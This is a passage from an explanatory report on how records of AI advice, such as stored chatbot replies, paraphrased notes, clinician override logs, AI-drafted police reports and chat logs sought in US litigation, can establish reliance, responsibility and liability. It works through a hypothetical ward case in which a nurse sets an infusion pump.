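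The economist Oren Ziv, however, told ABC News (2025) that 99% of trade economists had never seen such a formula, so a specialist would have been unlikely to come up with it independently. But whoever devised it may not have been a specialist, and dividing the deficit by imports is about the simplest way to turn a trade deficit into a percentage.

The resemblance supports the chatbot theory only to the extent that a person would have been less likely to devise the same formula. Suppose a chatbot would produce this formula 90% of the time, and an adviser in a hurry 60% of the time. The match then multiplies the odds in favour of the chatbot by only 1.5. A chatbot and an adviser could also have reached the same formula independently by drawing on the same earlier writing. The claim that the tariffs came from a chatbot therefore remains unconfirmed.

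An aide's saved conversation, dated before the announcement, would be much better evidence. It could show that a chatbot had given someone in the government the formula. It would not show that the option Trump chose came from that conversation, or that nobody would have given him the same option without it.

A match between the advice and what was done is stronger evidence when the detail is unusual. If the reply had recommended 4.37 ml/h and the pump's memory showed 4.37, the match would be strong evidence that the nurse relied on the reply, because coincidence would be implausible. It would not show that the outcome depended on the reply, because she might otherwise have set 4.4, with the same effect on the patient.

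### When several things contributed

The probability of necessity is awkward to apply when either of two sources would have been enough. Say the nurse consulted both the AI system and the printed protocol, found 4.0 in both, and would have been convinced by either alone. If one had been missing, she would still have set 4.0. Neither was necessary, so each has a probability of necessity of zero, although it seems wrong to conclude that neither contributed.

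Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, define a measure for such cases. A contributor's *degree of responsibility* is 1/(1 + k), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the outcome depend on that contributor. In their example, a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0. Five other voters would have to switch sides before any one vote became decisive, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the result is 6 to 5, every vote for the winner is decisive, and each of those six voters has a degree of 1.

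On the ward, the outcome would depend on the AI system's reply if one thing changed: the figure in the protocol. So k is 1 and the reply's degree of responsibility is 1/2. If a pharmacist had also recommended 4.0, and that advice alone would have been enough, k would be 2 and the degree would be 1/3. The nurse's action has a degree of 1 in both cases, because the rate would not have changed if she had left the pump alone.

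These numbers measure how close each contributor came to being decisive. They are not shares of the blame or the compensation, and they can add up to far more than 1, as they do for the six voters in the close election.

The order of events also matters. Chockler and Halpern describe two children, Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. Billy's throw would have broken the bottle a moment later, but it was not a cause, so its degree of responsibility is 0. Likewise, if the nurse followed the reply and never opened the protocol, the protocol contributed nothing to the outcome, even though she would have used it if the AI system had been down.

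In that version the reply's own degree is 1 if the analyst may imagine that the protocol stays in its folder even when no reply arrives, and 1/2 if that seems too unrealistic. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, reviews a refinement that accounts for what is normal or typical, because people's judgements about causes depend on it.

Chockler and Halpern assume that the analyst already knows all the relevant facts and how they interact. On the ward, those facts include whether the nurse opened the protocol and what would have convinced her, and the advice record contains neither. An analyst can use their measure to organise evidence about reliance, but not to replace missing evidence.

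They define *degree of blame* separately, as a person's average degree of responsibility across the situations that person thought possible before acting, weighted by how likely each seemed. In a firing squad of ten where one unknown rifle holds a live bullet, only the marksman with that rifle is responsible for the death, but each marksman has a degree of blame of 1/10. If the nurse had thought there was a 1 in 20 chance that raising the rate to 4.0 would cause the harm, with no other cause at work, her degree of blame would be 0.05. If the reply had warned that this happens to half of patients with such poor kidney results, and she had believed it, her degree of blame would be 0.5.

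An advice record is more useful for this purpose than an action log because it preserves the information available to the nurse when she decided. Chockler and Halpern also note that a lawyer may argue from what a person should have known. A warning in the advice would support that argument even if the nurse never scrolled down to it.

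## What is lost when people paraphrase, mix or discard AI text

A record of AI advice preserves what the system wrote, but people seldom pass the advice on in that form. They paraphrase it, mix it with their own writing or ignore it, and each of these loses different evidence. For example, if a nurse's summary of a reply leaves out a warning, a colleague who hears only the summary won't get the warning.

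### A recommendation retold twice

Suppose the reply on the ward is conditional: the nurse should raise the rate to 4.0 ml/h if the pump holds a half-strength syringe. She checks that it does and sets the pump. The advice is then retold twice.

| Time | Form | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| 02:10 | AI system's reply | If the syringe is half strength, raise the rate to 4.0 ml/h |
| 02:20 | Night nurse's note in the chart | AI advises 4.0 ml/h, syringe checked |
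| 07:30 | Spoken handover to the day nurse | He should be on 4 |

At nine o'clock the day nurse loads a full-strength syringe and leaves the rate unchanged, so the patient gets twice the intended dose. The condition could be left out without anyone being careless. The night nurse had confirmed that it was met, so her note was true, and the day nurse didn't need to know the condition until the syringe changed.

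People remember the figure of 4, and the pump has stored it. Investigators with no other evidence would conclude that the AI system had recommended 4.0 without qualification, and would look for a fault in the model. The chart note would help a little, but "syringe checked" could mean that the nurse had checked the label, the fit or the expiry date. The stored exchange would show that the recommendation had a condition, and that the condition was lost after 02:10. If the night nurse had put the conversation's identifier in her note, investigators could have found the original at once, and the day nurse could have read it before she changed the syringe.

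### Searching stored replies for a reworded passage

Without an identifier, an investigator could try to trace the reworded passage back to the reply. Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, tested a way to do this, though their aim was to recognise AI-written text such as fake articles and homework. Most detectors at the time relied on statistical traces in the wording, which paraphrasing can remove. One detector, DetectGPT, recognised 70.3% of one model's unaltered passages, but only 4.6% after another model had reworded them while barely changing their meaning.

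Krishna and colleagues proposed that the provider keep a copy of every output and count a disputed passage as a match if it is similar enough to any of them. With 15 million outputs stored, this search found 97.3% of reworded passages in a collection based on books and 80.4% in one based on Wikipedia, while wrongly matching 1% of human writing. Comparing shared words worked better than comparing computed meanings.

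Such a search is more useful to an inquiry than a detector, because a match leads to the original reply, with its condition intact, while a detector can indicate at most that a machine wrote the passage. But in the design that Krishna and colleagues tested, an outsider who submits a passage learns only whether it matched, so the investigator would still need the provider to hand over the reply.

The search works poorly on short text, which is a serious obstacle on the ward. It found fewer than a quarter of reworded 20-token passages and became reliable only at about 50 tokens. The night nurse's note has six words. A discharge letter would be long enough, but some matches would be false. If a hospital checked 1,000 letters, 50 of which contained reworded AI advice, a search that found 80% of those 50 would correctly identify 40 and wrongly flag nine or ten others. Even a correct match does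 not show whether the nurse or the AI system had the thought first, because the system may have repeated a sentence from her prompt.

Repeated rewording weakens the search. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), a survey, cites an experiment in which five rounds of rewording cut the accuracy of such searches by 75%. The survey notes that it was unclear whether the search had missed passages that still meant the same or the rewording had changed their meaning. Similarly, when an investigator finds no match, the advice may have come from another source or may have been reworded too much to recognise.

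These tests used models that companies have long since replaced, but Krishna and colleagues point out that the quality of a model's writing doesn't affect a search that only compares texts. In 2026 the more practical obstacle is that the replies may no longer exist, because providers delete API logs after 30 days and have zero-retention agreements. Providers also have no copies of replies from models that people run on their own machines. A hospital that kept its own copies could run the search itself, and having fewer records to search would help. On the Wikipedia passages, the success rate fell from 90.0% with a million stored outputs to 80.4% with 15 million.

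### Whose idea it was

When people mix AI text with their own, the words survive, but the record no longer shows which ones came from the AI. Investigators can then ask the person who wrote the final version. *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2025) tested how well such a person remembers which words came from the AI.

They gave 184 people eight practical problems each, such as how to reduce plastic waste in the oceans. Participants produced five short ideas for each problem, then wrote a sentence explaining each idea. They had a chatbot for half of the ideas and half of the sentences, so they had it for both steps, only one, or neither. About a week later, they saw their 40 sentences again, mixed with 20 they had never seen. For each sentence they remembered working on, they said whether the idea and the wording had come from them alone or with AI support. Few had guessed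 that there would be a memory test.

| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Right about the idea | Right about the sentence | Confidence about the idea, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 92.4% | 91.5% | 85.2 |
| AI | Person | 37.7% | 79.0% | 80.0 |
| Person | AI | 64.0% | 80.0% | 80.3 |
| AI | AI | 79.3% | 89.2% | 78.9 |

When people had written up an AI idea in their own words, they identified whose idea it was less than half the time, which is worse than guessing at random between the two possible answers. They usually claimed the idea as their own, and their average confidence was still 80 out of 100. In the two mixed combinations, people's confidence about the idea had almost no relation to whether they were right.

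Zindulka and colleagues also fitted a model that separates memory from guesswork, and estimated that participants remembered the source of only 39% of the ideas they recognised, compared with 62% of the sentences. When participants guessed, they tended to credit themselves with ideas and the AI with wording. They also claimed to have worked on about a quarter of the sentences they had never seen.

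The night nurse who reads a reply and writes the chart note herself is in the worst row of the table. If an inquiry asks her a week later whether 4.0 was her own idea, she may answer honestly and be wrong, and her certainty would be weak evidence that she was right. She might remember better than the participants did, because a patient's collapse is more memorable than an online exercise. But she would also have a stake in the answer, and the inquiry might not question her until months later.

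If a colleague had suggested the rate, the colleague might remember doing so. With an AI system there is no second person to remember, as Zindulka and colleagues observe, so the software has to keep track. They mention HaLLMark, an experimental tool by Hoque and colleagues that records a writer's prompts and the AI's contributions. Such a record would show whose words entered the text and when, but not whether the writer had thought of the idea before she saw the AI's version.

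### Police reports drafted by AI

American police departments have adopted Draft One, an Axon product that mixes AI and human text in documents that courts rely on. It uses a variant of ChatGPT to turn audio from an officer's body camera into a draft report, with bracketed gaps for details the officer should add. The officer edits the draft, signs a statement that they have reviewed it, and transfers the text to the department's records.

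The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that opposes AI-written police reports, examined public records and Axon's manuals. EFF (2025) found that Draft One, Axon's AI report-writing tool, kept neither its first draft nor any later version. The draft disappeared when the officer closed the window, and nothing in the final report distinguished the officer's words from the AI's. The audit log recorded that an officer had requested a draft and signed the statement, but not what the officer or the AI had written.

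An Axon product manager told a panel that the company did not store the original draft "by design", to avoid creating "disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors.

EFF gives the example of a person who says "yeah" only to show that they are listening. A report might present this as agreement, or even as a confession. A court can check the recording to find out what the person said, but without the draft it can't tell whether the AI made the mistake and the officer missed it, or the officer added it. EFF warns that a dishonest officer could blame the AI. An honest officer whose draft was wrong couldn't prove it either. The only evidence of who wrote what would be the officer's memory, and the memory experiment suggests how unreliable that could be. Generating a new draft from the same recording wouldn't settle the matter, because the AI might interpret the sound differently the second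 time.

Axon defended its design in a statement to Ars Technica for *Cops’ favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used*. It said that a human officer must edit, review and approve every report and remains responsible for it, and that police departments have long saved only the final version. Another Axon employee compared Draft One to a word processor, saying nobody expects an officer to keep every draft. EFF replied that a document written in a word processor has one author, while a Draft One report comes from two parties and should count as two records.

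Axon's argument is reasonable about responsibility for the signed report, because the officer vouches for every word regardless of who drafted it. It is much weaker when the aim is to show who wrote what or to learn from errors, because a department needs the drafts to find out how often the AI mishears people or how often officers correct it.

Some police departments could not list the reports that AI had helped to write. The police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they had no way to search for them. The Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office found more than 3,000 from about four months, but only because it required each one to include a line mentioning Draft One. Axon, the vendor, tracked which reports used Draft One, and exported the data for a Colorado department that had struggled to find its own AI-assisted reports.

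California's Senate Bill 524 regulates police reports written with AI. The governor signed it on 10 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. According to Gov1's *Calif. passes transparency requirements for police use of generative AI report writing*, California was the first state to make officers publicly disclose that they had drafted a report with AI. An analysis for the California Legislature sets out the main duties. The report must name the AI program and state that AI wrote all or part of it, and the officer must sign to verify the facts. The department must keep the first draft for as long as the final report. ETO AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies, adds that departments must record who used the AI and which footage it drew on, and that the draft does not count as the officer's own statement.

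Departments must keep the initial draft "produced solely by AI", in the words of a second analysis for the California Legislature. Anyone can compare it with the signed report to see what changed and whether the AI's draft contained the false confession. But the comparison leaves out any drafts in between, so if the officer asked the AI to revise a paragraph halfway through, the new wording might look like the officer's own. The version of the bill that the Legislature considered in April 2025 would have closed this gap by requiring departments to keep all drafts and the program to keep every change the officer made.

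EFF had argued that Draft One could not comply with the bill, but Axon appears to have adapted. Its *Draft One User Guide* (2026) lists a report on the retention of original AI-generated drafts. Axon also says it plans to have Draft One learn each department's style so that officers need to make fewer edits, which may make those drafts less informative. An officer's corrections are the best sign that they read the draft. If most drafts need none, an unchanged report could mean that the officer checked it carefully and found nothing wrong, or that they never read it.

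Prosecutors in King County, Washington, avoided the problem by refusing to accept any police narrative written with AI help. That keeps authorship clear as long as officers comply, but a department with no record of AI use would find it hard to tell whether they do.

### Bad advice that nobody follows

A nurse who reads an AI's recommendation to set a pump to 4.0, thinks it too high and leaves the pump at 2.0 may have saved the patient's life. The stored exchange may still contain the bad recommendation, but not her refusal or her reason for it. Since the patient wasn't harmed, nobody is likely to look at the recommendation or her decision to reject it.

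When staff discard wrong AI advice without recording it, the record of incidents can be seriously misleading. Suppose a hospital's AI system gives 1,000 pieces of advice a month, of which 100 are wrong. Staff reject 80 of the wrong ones and follow the other 20, each of which harms a patient. The next month the staff are busier, or trust the system more, and reject only 60. Recorded harm doubles to 40 cases, even though the AI gives wrong advice no more often than before.

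| Month | Wrong advice | Quietly rejected | Cases of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Second, if readers become less careful | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Second, if the AI becomes less accurate | 200 | 160 | 40 |

The hospital would have 40 incident reports in either version of the second month, so it couldn't tell from the count which had happened. It might spend months looking for a fault in the model when it needed to reduce the night shift's workload.

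If the hospital keeps the exchanges, it can distinguish between the two explanations without asking staff for anything. Experts could judge a random sample of 200 replies from the second month. They would expect to find about 20 wrong replies if the AI had not changed and about 40 if its error rate had doubled. Chance alone would rarely produce a difference that large.

Counting refusals can hide a rise in harm, because people also reject good advice. Say readers refuse 90 of the 900 correct replies each month. If they become less careful about the wrong ones and refuse 60 instead of 80, total refusals fall only from 170 to 150, or about 12%, while harm doubles. The hospital would need to know which refusals were right.

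*Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (2026) reports a study in which clinicians diagnosed ear conditions from images, saw an AI system's diagnosis and then gave a final answer. They initially disagreed with the AI in 499 of 1,300 assessments and rejected its advice in 104 of those. Only 33 of the 104 final diagnoses were correct. The researchers had each clinician's first answer, so they could also count the AI's effect in both directions. After AI support, 384 initial errors became correct diagnoses and 46 correct diagnoses became errors. A ward that stored only the AI's replies and the final treatment couldn't calculate either of these last two figures.

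If an AI system sets the pump itself, no one reads its commands first to catch mistakes. All 100 wrong commands would reach patients unless another safeguard stopped them, so the number of incidents would closely follow the AI's error rate. The incident count would then be clearer evidence about the AI, but 80 more patients would be harmed in the first month.

### The reasons clinicians give for overriding alerts

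The obvious way to record when people silently discard advice is to make them accept, alter or refuse each piece before they can continue, much as pilots answer controllers with standard replies. Hospitals have long done something similar with prescribing software, which warns doctors about dangerous drug combinations and often prompts them for a reason when they override a warning. These alerts mostly follow fixed rules and are much shorter than a chatbot's reply, but doctors' responses to them show what busy professionals enter when they have to explain a decision.

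In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013) compared doctors' recorded reasons for overriding alerts with patients' charts at 36 American primary care practices. The doctors had overridden about 60% of nearly 25,000 alerts, choosing a reason from a list each time. The researchers reviewed 496 overrides by the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates and judged 338 appropriate.

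| Recorded reason | Cases checked | What the charts showed |
|---|---|---|
| Will monitor as recommended | 121 | Monitoring took place in 43 (35.5%) |
| Will adjust dose as recommended | 35 | The clinician adjusted the dose or monitored as needed in 21 (60%) |
| Other, with no explanation | 80 | The notes contained a possible reason in 70 (87.5%) |

A clinician who selected "will monitor" may have meant it and then forgotten, so the entry is poor evidence of what happened next. The clinicians who left the explanation blank usually had a plausible reason, which the researchers could find elsewhere in the chart. The sample came from the doctors who overrode alerts most often, and others may keep better records. But *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2023), which studied a different hospital, also found that "will monitor" was the most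 common reason, at 33% of overrides. Clinicians may choose it partly because it sounds responsible and takes one click.

Where alerts are very frequent, the reasons doctors record for overriding them can lose nearly all meaning. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) examined 4.2 million overrides at two hospitals in Riyadh. For 37.7% of them, doctors picked the menu option for giving no reason. Another 43.3% carried the reason "Physician Approved Override", which only repeats that a physician overrode the alert, so about 81% of the entries explained nothing. Doctors typed a comment in fewer than one case in 200, and 68% of those comments were strings such as "CCCC" or "Gjgfh".

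Most of the decisions behind these entries were probably sound. Two pharmacists reviewed 307 of the overrides and judged 79% of them appropriate. But someone reading only the log could not tell which overrides were dangerous.

A stricter design produced better comments but also new problems. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (Samal, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examines an alert that recommended treatment for patients with kidney disease and high blood pressure. It appeared when a doctor opened the patient's chart, and the doctor had to accept it, put it off until the next visit or give a reason for overriding it. Doctors overrode 59.6% of the 1,243 alerts. Some of their comments would help an investigator, such as a note that the patient had previously had dangerous swelling from the recommended drug. But one doctor entered only "x", and another complained in capitals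 about an alert that "STOPS ME FROM STARTING A VISIT".

Doctors could postpone the alert without giving an explanation, and they did so in 14.6% of cases. Samal and colleagues think some were short of time and others may have been avoiding the question. If refusing takes more effort than postponing, the record will show some refusals as postponements.

### What an acceptance shows

An entry of "accepted" is no more reliable. In the same trial, accepting the alert placed the recommended orders in a basket for the doctor to sign, and doctors signed only about a third of them. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses* (2022) found that many doctors who had apparently heeded an alert later reordered the same prescription. It therefore counted an identical order within 48 hours as an override.

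Records can also understate the influence of advice, because it can affect people who never accept it. In the trial that Samal and colleagues analysed, action was taken in line with the recommendation for 49.9% of patients whose doctors saw the alerts, compared with 34.6% of those whose doctors did not. Much of that influence seems to have come through orders that doctors placed outside the alert, which its log would not show.

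Agreeing with an AI is also different from relying on it. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026), a study of clinicians who used AI information in complex decisions, found many cases where clinicians agreed with the AI afterwards but denied that it had influenced them. They may have been right, or they may have been unable to tell, like the participants who forgot where their ideas came from.

### The cost of a compulsory note

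Each note takes little time, but the total can be large. If every override at the Riyadh hospitals had taken five seconds, doctors would have spent nearly 5,900 hours on them over the 31 months of the study. Most of that time would have gone into entries that explained nothing. Writing a thoughtful sentence takes longer than a click, perhaps 30 seconds, or more than eight hours for every 1,000 pieces of advice.

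People may also stop using the system or switch to one that takes less work. Sixteen of the 20 health professionals interviewed for *Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on the Use of AI* (2025) wanted AI tools that were simple and fitted into their existing software, and one family doctor said that nobody would use a tool that needed "constant clicks". If a nurse uses a chatbot on her own phone instead, the hospital has no record of the advice. Others may worry that they will be held liable if they record rejecting the AI's advice and it turns out to have been right, which could discourage honest notes.

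A compulsory step can even cause harm. Samal and colleagues found four cases in which doctors seemed to have ordered a drug by mistake through the alert. In one, the patient noticed an unfamiliar blood pressure medicine on the list and wrote to ask about it. The doctor replied that there may have been a misunderstanding and cancelled the order.

A hospital can more easily justify compulsory notes if it requires fewer of them. *Exploration and practice of AI-enabled smart caregiver-free ward* (2026) describes a hospital in Shenzhen where a physician must review every traditional Chinese medicine diagnosis that the AI system proposes. The physician can accept the diagnosis, change it and record why, or reject it and write one without the AI. The software logs every override automatically. Physicians therefore don't have to write a reason when they accept the AI's diagnosis.

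*Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making* (2026), a review, recommends that when clinicians use patient-specific AI output, the record identify the output they reviewed, its main limitations and their interpretation of it. Such a note is much more useful than a click, and a surgeon could reasonably write one for a single major operation. But the review focuses on output that contributed to a decision. Advice that a clinician read and dismissed could easily fall outside it, so these notes would not capture much of the advice that clinicians discard without comment.

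On the ward, software could establish most of the facts without interrupting anyone, by comparing the recommended rate with the rate in the pump's memory and marking the advice as apparently followed, altered or refused. It could ask the nurse for a reason only when she departs from the advice on a dangerous drug, and let her answer after she has dealt with the patient but before the shift ends. This would probably produce fewer entries like "CCCC" than asking after every reply. This method works only when the advice leads to an action that a machine records. If the reply had told the nurse to wait an hour before calling a doctor, only she could record whether that was why she waited.

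## Using the records in court to establish liability

The AI system's reply can help the patient's family in a lawsuit only if they can obtain it and use it in court. Courts have powers to obtain records that a hospital's own inquiry usually lacks. In an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant records from the other before trial, a stage called *discovery*, and a judge can order a party to hand them over. In criminal cases, investigators can seize records under a warrant. Federal judges in New York have recently ruled on AI conversations obtained in each of these ways.

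### A defendant's conversations with Claude

In October 2025 a grand jury charged Bradley Heppner, a company executive, with defrauding investors of more than $150 million. He pleaded not guilty. When FBI agents searched his home in connection with his arrest, they seized about 31 documents recording his conversations with Anthropic's Claude. He had used Claude to work out what he might argue in his defence after learning that he was the target of the investigation. His lawyers had not asked him to do so. They objected to the government reading the documents, and the government agreed to set them aside until the judge ruled.

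The lawyers relied on two protections. *Attorney–client privilege* covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for legal advice, and the *work product* doctrine covers material prepared for a case by lawyers or at their request. In *United States v. Heppner*, Judge Jed Rakoff (2026) ruled that neither applied. He believed no American court had decided the question before.

Claude is not a lawyer, and Rakoff considered that enough to defeat the privilege claim. He added that the conversations were not confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy let the company collect users' inputs and Claude's replies, train on both, and disclose them to third parties, including government regulators. He found it harder to decide whether Heppner had been seeking legal advice, since the defence said Heppner had always meant to discuss the results with his lawyers. Rakoff reasoned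 that Heppner needed to be seeking the advice from Claude, which disclaims giving any. Showing the documents to his lawyers afterwards could not make them privileged. Heppner had also given up any privilege over information from his lawyers by typing it into Claude.

The work product claim failed because Heppner had acted on his own initiative. His lawyers conceded that the documents had affected their strategy but did not reflect it when he created them. Rakoff suggested the result might have been different if the lawyers had told Heppner to use Claude, since it might then have counted as their agent.

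Other courts may not follow Rakoff. *Public AI Use Not Privileged*, by the law firm Steptoe, says his point about confidentiality is hard to reconcile with ordinary practice, in which lawyers claim privilege over emails that pass through outside servers with similar disclaimers. *Gen AI Functions as an Interlocutor*, from the NDNY FCBA, a New York federal bar association, says he was probably right about privilege. It discusses his ruling alongside *Warner v. Gilbarco*, decided a week earlier, which AI Law Wiki's *United States v Heppner* describes as protecting work product made with AI.

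The nurse's question at 02:10 would have an even weaker claim to privilege, because she was asking about a dose. The ruling matters more for what she types the next morning. If she asks a chatbot whether she made a mistake, the family's lawyers may be able to obtain that conversation too, and she may have been less guarded in it than in a statement to the hospital. People who know this may be less willing to write honest notes about why they followed or refused advice, unless a lawyer asks for them.

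The prosecutors also did not need Anthropic's help to get the records, because Heppner had copies at home. Keeping a copy protects a user if the developer withholds the record, but here the prosecutors could use Heppner's copies too. Rakoff decided that the government could read the documents, but did not rule on what they proved.

### Twenty million conversations

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles to build ChatGPT. Other publishers and authors brought similar cases, and the court combined them. Judges in these cases have had to decide how much stored AI text a company must show its opponents, although none of the claims concerns harmful advice.

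OpenAI's defence is *fair use*, a rule of American copyright law that allows some copying without the owner's permission. The defence depends partly on whether the copying harms the market for the original. The plaintiffs wanted ChatGPT's logs so they could find out how often it reproduced their articles or gave people a substitute for reading them.

The plaintiffs asked for 120 million conversations. OpenAI offered 20 million of the tens of billions it held, with identifying details removed, and the plaintiffs accepted this as a start. In October 2025, OpenAI proposed instead to search the sample itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' works (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit*). Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who handles disputes over evidence in the case, rejected this and ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her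 decision on 5 January 2026.

Wang had reasoned that even conversations without the plaintiffs' text were relevant, because they could show whether ChatGPT competes with newspapers. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* quotes Stein's finding that Wang had "adequately balanced" users' privacy interests against the relevance of the logs. Stein relied on the reduced number of conversations, the removal of identifying details and an existing court order limiting how the plaintiffs could use the material. OpenAI had cited a case about wiretapped phone calls, but Stein answered that ChatGPT's users had given their words to the company voluntarily. Rakoff cited Stein's ruling the following month when he ruled against Heppner.

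A vendor is therefore unlikely to defeat a family's request just by saying conversations are private. But the publishers can learn how ChatGPT behaves across millions of conversations without knowing users' names. The family needs one particular conversation with its time and account, which are the details a company removes to protect privacy.

According to a motion by the News Plaintiffs (2026), OpenAI's first version of the sample, in December 2025, had more than 19 billion redactions made with an AI tool, or roughly a thousand per conversation. Wang called the result "unusable", and OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions in January 2026. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reported that in March she ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs. These dated from before OpenAI installed a filter to stop ChatGPT reproducing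 protected text, so the filter could not have hidden what earlier versions did.

Litigation on this scale is expensive. *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI in high-stakes AI copyright fight* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026) reports that the Times has spent more than $28 million on lawsuits against AI companies, including one against Perplexity. A family that has the conversation's identifier is asking for much less data, and a vendor could hardly call the search a heavy burden. The cost would rise sharply if the family wanted to prove that the system often recommended dangerous doses and that the vendor should have noticed, because they would need a large sample of other people's conversations and experts to analyse it.

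### The dispute over deleted conversations

American companies must suspend routine deletion of relevant records when they are sued. In January 2025 the news plaintiffs complained that OpenAI was still deleting ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI answered that it had no existing way to keep only the conversations that mentioned the plaintiffs' articles. On 13 May Wang ordered it to preserve all the output logs it would otherwise delete, including chats that users had erased.

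OpenAI asked for the order to be reversed. According to a ruling in *In re Open AI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig* (2025), it argued that it had kept tens of billions of conversations, so the few it had destroyed could not matter much. It also argued that the order disregarded users' privacy because of speculation about what the deleted chats might contain. In June, Stein refused to change the order. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he thought it a "permissible inference" that some users delete chats because they may be infringing copyright. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* says the company later regained permission to let users delete their chats.

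Stein's inference matters because OpenAI's argument depends on the missing conversations resembling the surviving ones. Suppose ChatGPT copied an article in 2% of the conversations that survive but in 10% of those that users deleted. A sample of 20 million that included a million deleted conversations would contain 480,000 copies. If a company replaced the deleted million with surviving conversations, the sample would contain 400,000, and no one could detect the difference from the sample alone.

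The same could happen with medical advice. A nurse whose patient was harmed has more reason to delete a conversation than one whose patient recovered, so a court that looked only at surviving conversations could underestimate how often the system gave dangerous advice. Nurses usually cannot delete entries from a pump's memory or an agent's log, so those records are less prone to this bias.

On 9 July 2026 the news plaintiffs asked the court to punish OpenAI for its handling of the evidence. They allege it compressed ChatGPT logs on at least 24 occasions after the Times sued, which made tens of billions of conversations unsearchable. They also say it destroyed nearly all its API logs, along with billions of consumer chats that users had deleted or had set not to be saved.

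The News Plaintiffs also allege that the deletions continued after Wang's order. They say that more than a million conversations chosen for the 20 million sample disappeared before OpenAI produced it, and that OpenAI replaced them with others. OpenAI replaced another 731,402 because of what it called a processing error. The plaintiffs argue that the substitutions left too few conversations in which ChatGPT had fetched pages from the web, a common way for it to use recent news.

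The plaintiffs' most serious charge is that OpenAI misled the court about what it could search. In May 2025 an OpenAI employee, Vincent Monaco, declared under oath that the company had no mechanism for searching a large set of logs for particular content. The plaintiffs say his testimony in April 2026 showed that OpenAI had already built tools for such searches and used them to look for their articles. They also say it had a set of 78 million conversations with identifying details removed. Much of this testimony is blacked out in the public copy of the motion, so outsiders cannot check whether it supports the plaintiffs' reading.

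OpenAI denies wrongdoing. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told O'Brien and Noveck that the claims were "blatantly false allegations" and part of an effort to invade the privacy of people unconnected with the case. In its formal August response, OpenAI accused the plaintiffs of trying to "rewrite history" and avoid proving their claims, according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026). Mealey's' *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs’ Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026) adds that OpenAI described the disputed conduct as routine in heavily contested cases. OpenAI had earlier told the court that the 78 million conversations were not a new source because they came from the same body of data as the sample. It also accuses the Times of deleting evidence of its own use of OpenAI's models.

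The court does not appear to have ruled on the motion. OpenAI's account of the case runs to 30 October 2026 and mentions no decision, although OpenAI chose the entries and might leave out a defeat. On 2 November, Rijo (2026) reported in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that the parties were also still waiting for a ruling on fair use, the main question in the case.

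### When a missing record helps the other side

The plaintiffs want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample. They also want it to find that the logs contain, or would have contained, "substantial and systematic" copying of their articles, and tell the jury that the finding is binding. If the court agreed, they would no longer have to prove from the logs how often ChatGPT copied their work. Losing a record can therefore leave a company worse off than keeping an embarrassing one.

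Under the federal rule on lost electronic records, a judge can tell a jury to presume that lost material was unfavourable to the party that lost it only after finding that the party intended to keep it from its opponent. The judge can order milder remedies if the loss harmed the other side, and a court can separately punish a party for disobeying an order. The plaintiffs rely on all of these rules, so they could win some of what they ask for without proving that OpenAI meant to hide anything.

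For the family on the ward, much would depend on when the vendor deleted the record. If the vendor deleted it on its normal 30-day schedule, before anyone had complained or had reason to expect a lawsuit, a court would probably not hold the loss against the vendor. The family would have a much stronger argument if the vendor received their complaint in the second week and still let the record be deleted. Their lawyer may therefore want to start by sending the vendor a letter demanding that it keep the record.

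The letter should also go to the hospital. The news plaintiffs say OpenAI told them that it does not control the logs of its business customers' ChatGPT accounts. If a court accepted the same answer in the family's case, only the hospital, which would also be a defendant, could be ordered to produce the exchange.

All these rules apply to action logs too. If the model had set the pump itself, the family could demand its log from the same companies, and the companies could delete it on the same kinds of schedule. In court, the main advantage of written advice is that a reader may have kept a copy.

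### From the reply to a finding of fault

Once the family has the exchange, they still have to build a case from it. To win a negligence claim, a claimant generally has to show that the defendant owed the patient reasonable care, fell short of it and thereby caused the harm. The table compares how much each record on the ward would help.

| What the family must show | Stored exchange, if the nurse set the pump | Action log, if the model set it |
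|---|---|---|
| The defendant owed the patient care | No help; this depends on the law and the defendant's role | No help |
| The nurse fell short | Shows what she asked and what the reply said, but not what she checked | Little help, since she made no decision about the dose |
| The hospital fell short | May show that staff used the system for dosing | Shows that the hospital let the system act alone |
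| The maker fell short | Shows a bad reply, but seldom why the system produced it | Shows a bad command, but seldom why |
| The failure caused the harm | Only with the pump's data and evidence of what she would otherwise have done | Shows the command and the pump's response, but not the effect on the patient |

In a civil case, the family usually has to show that each of these is more likely than not. Causation is hard to show when the reply only repeated common practice.

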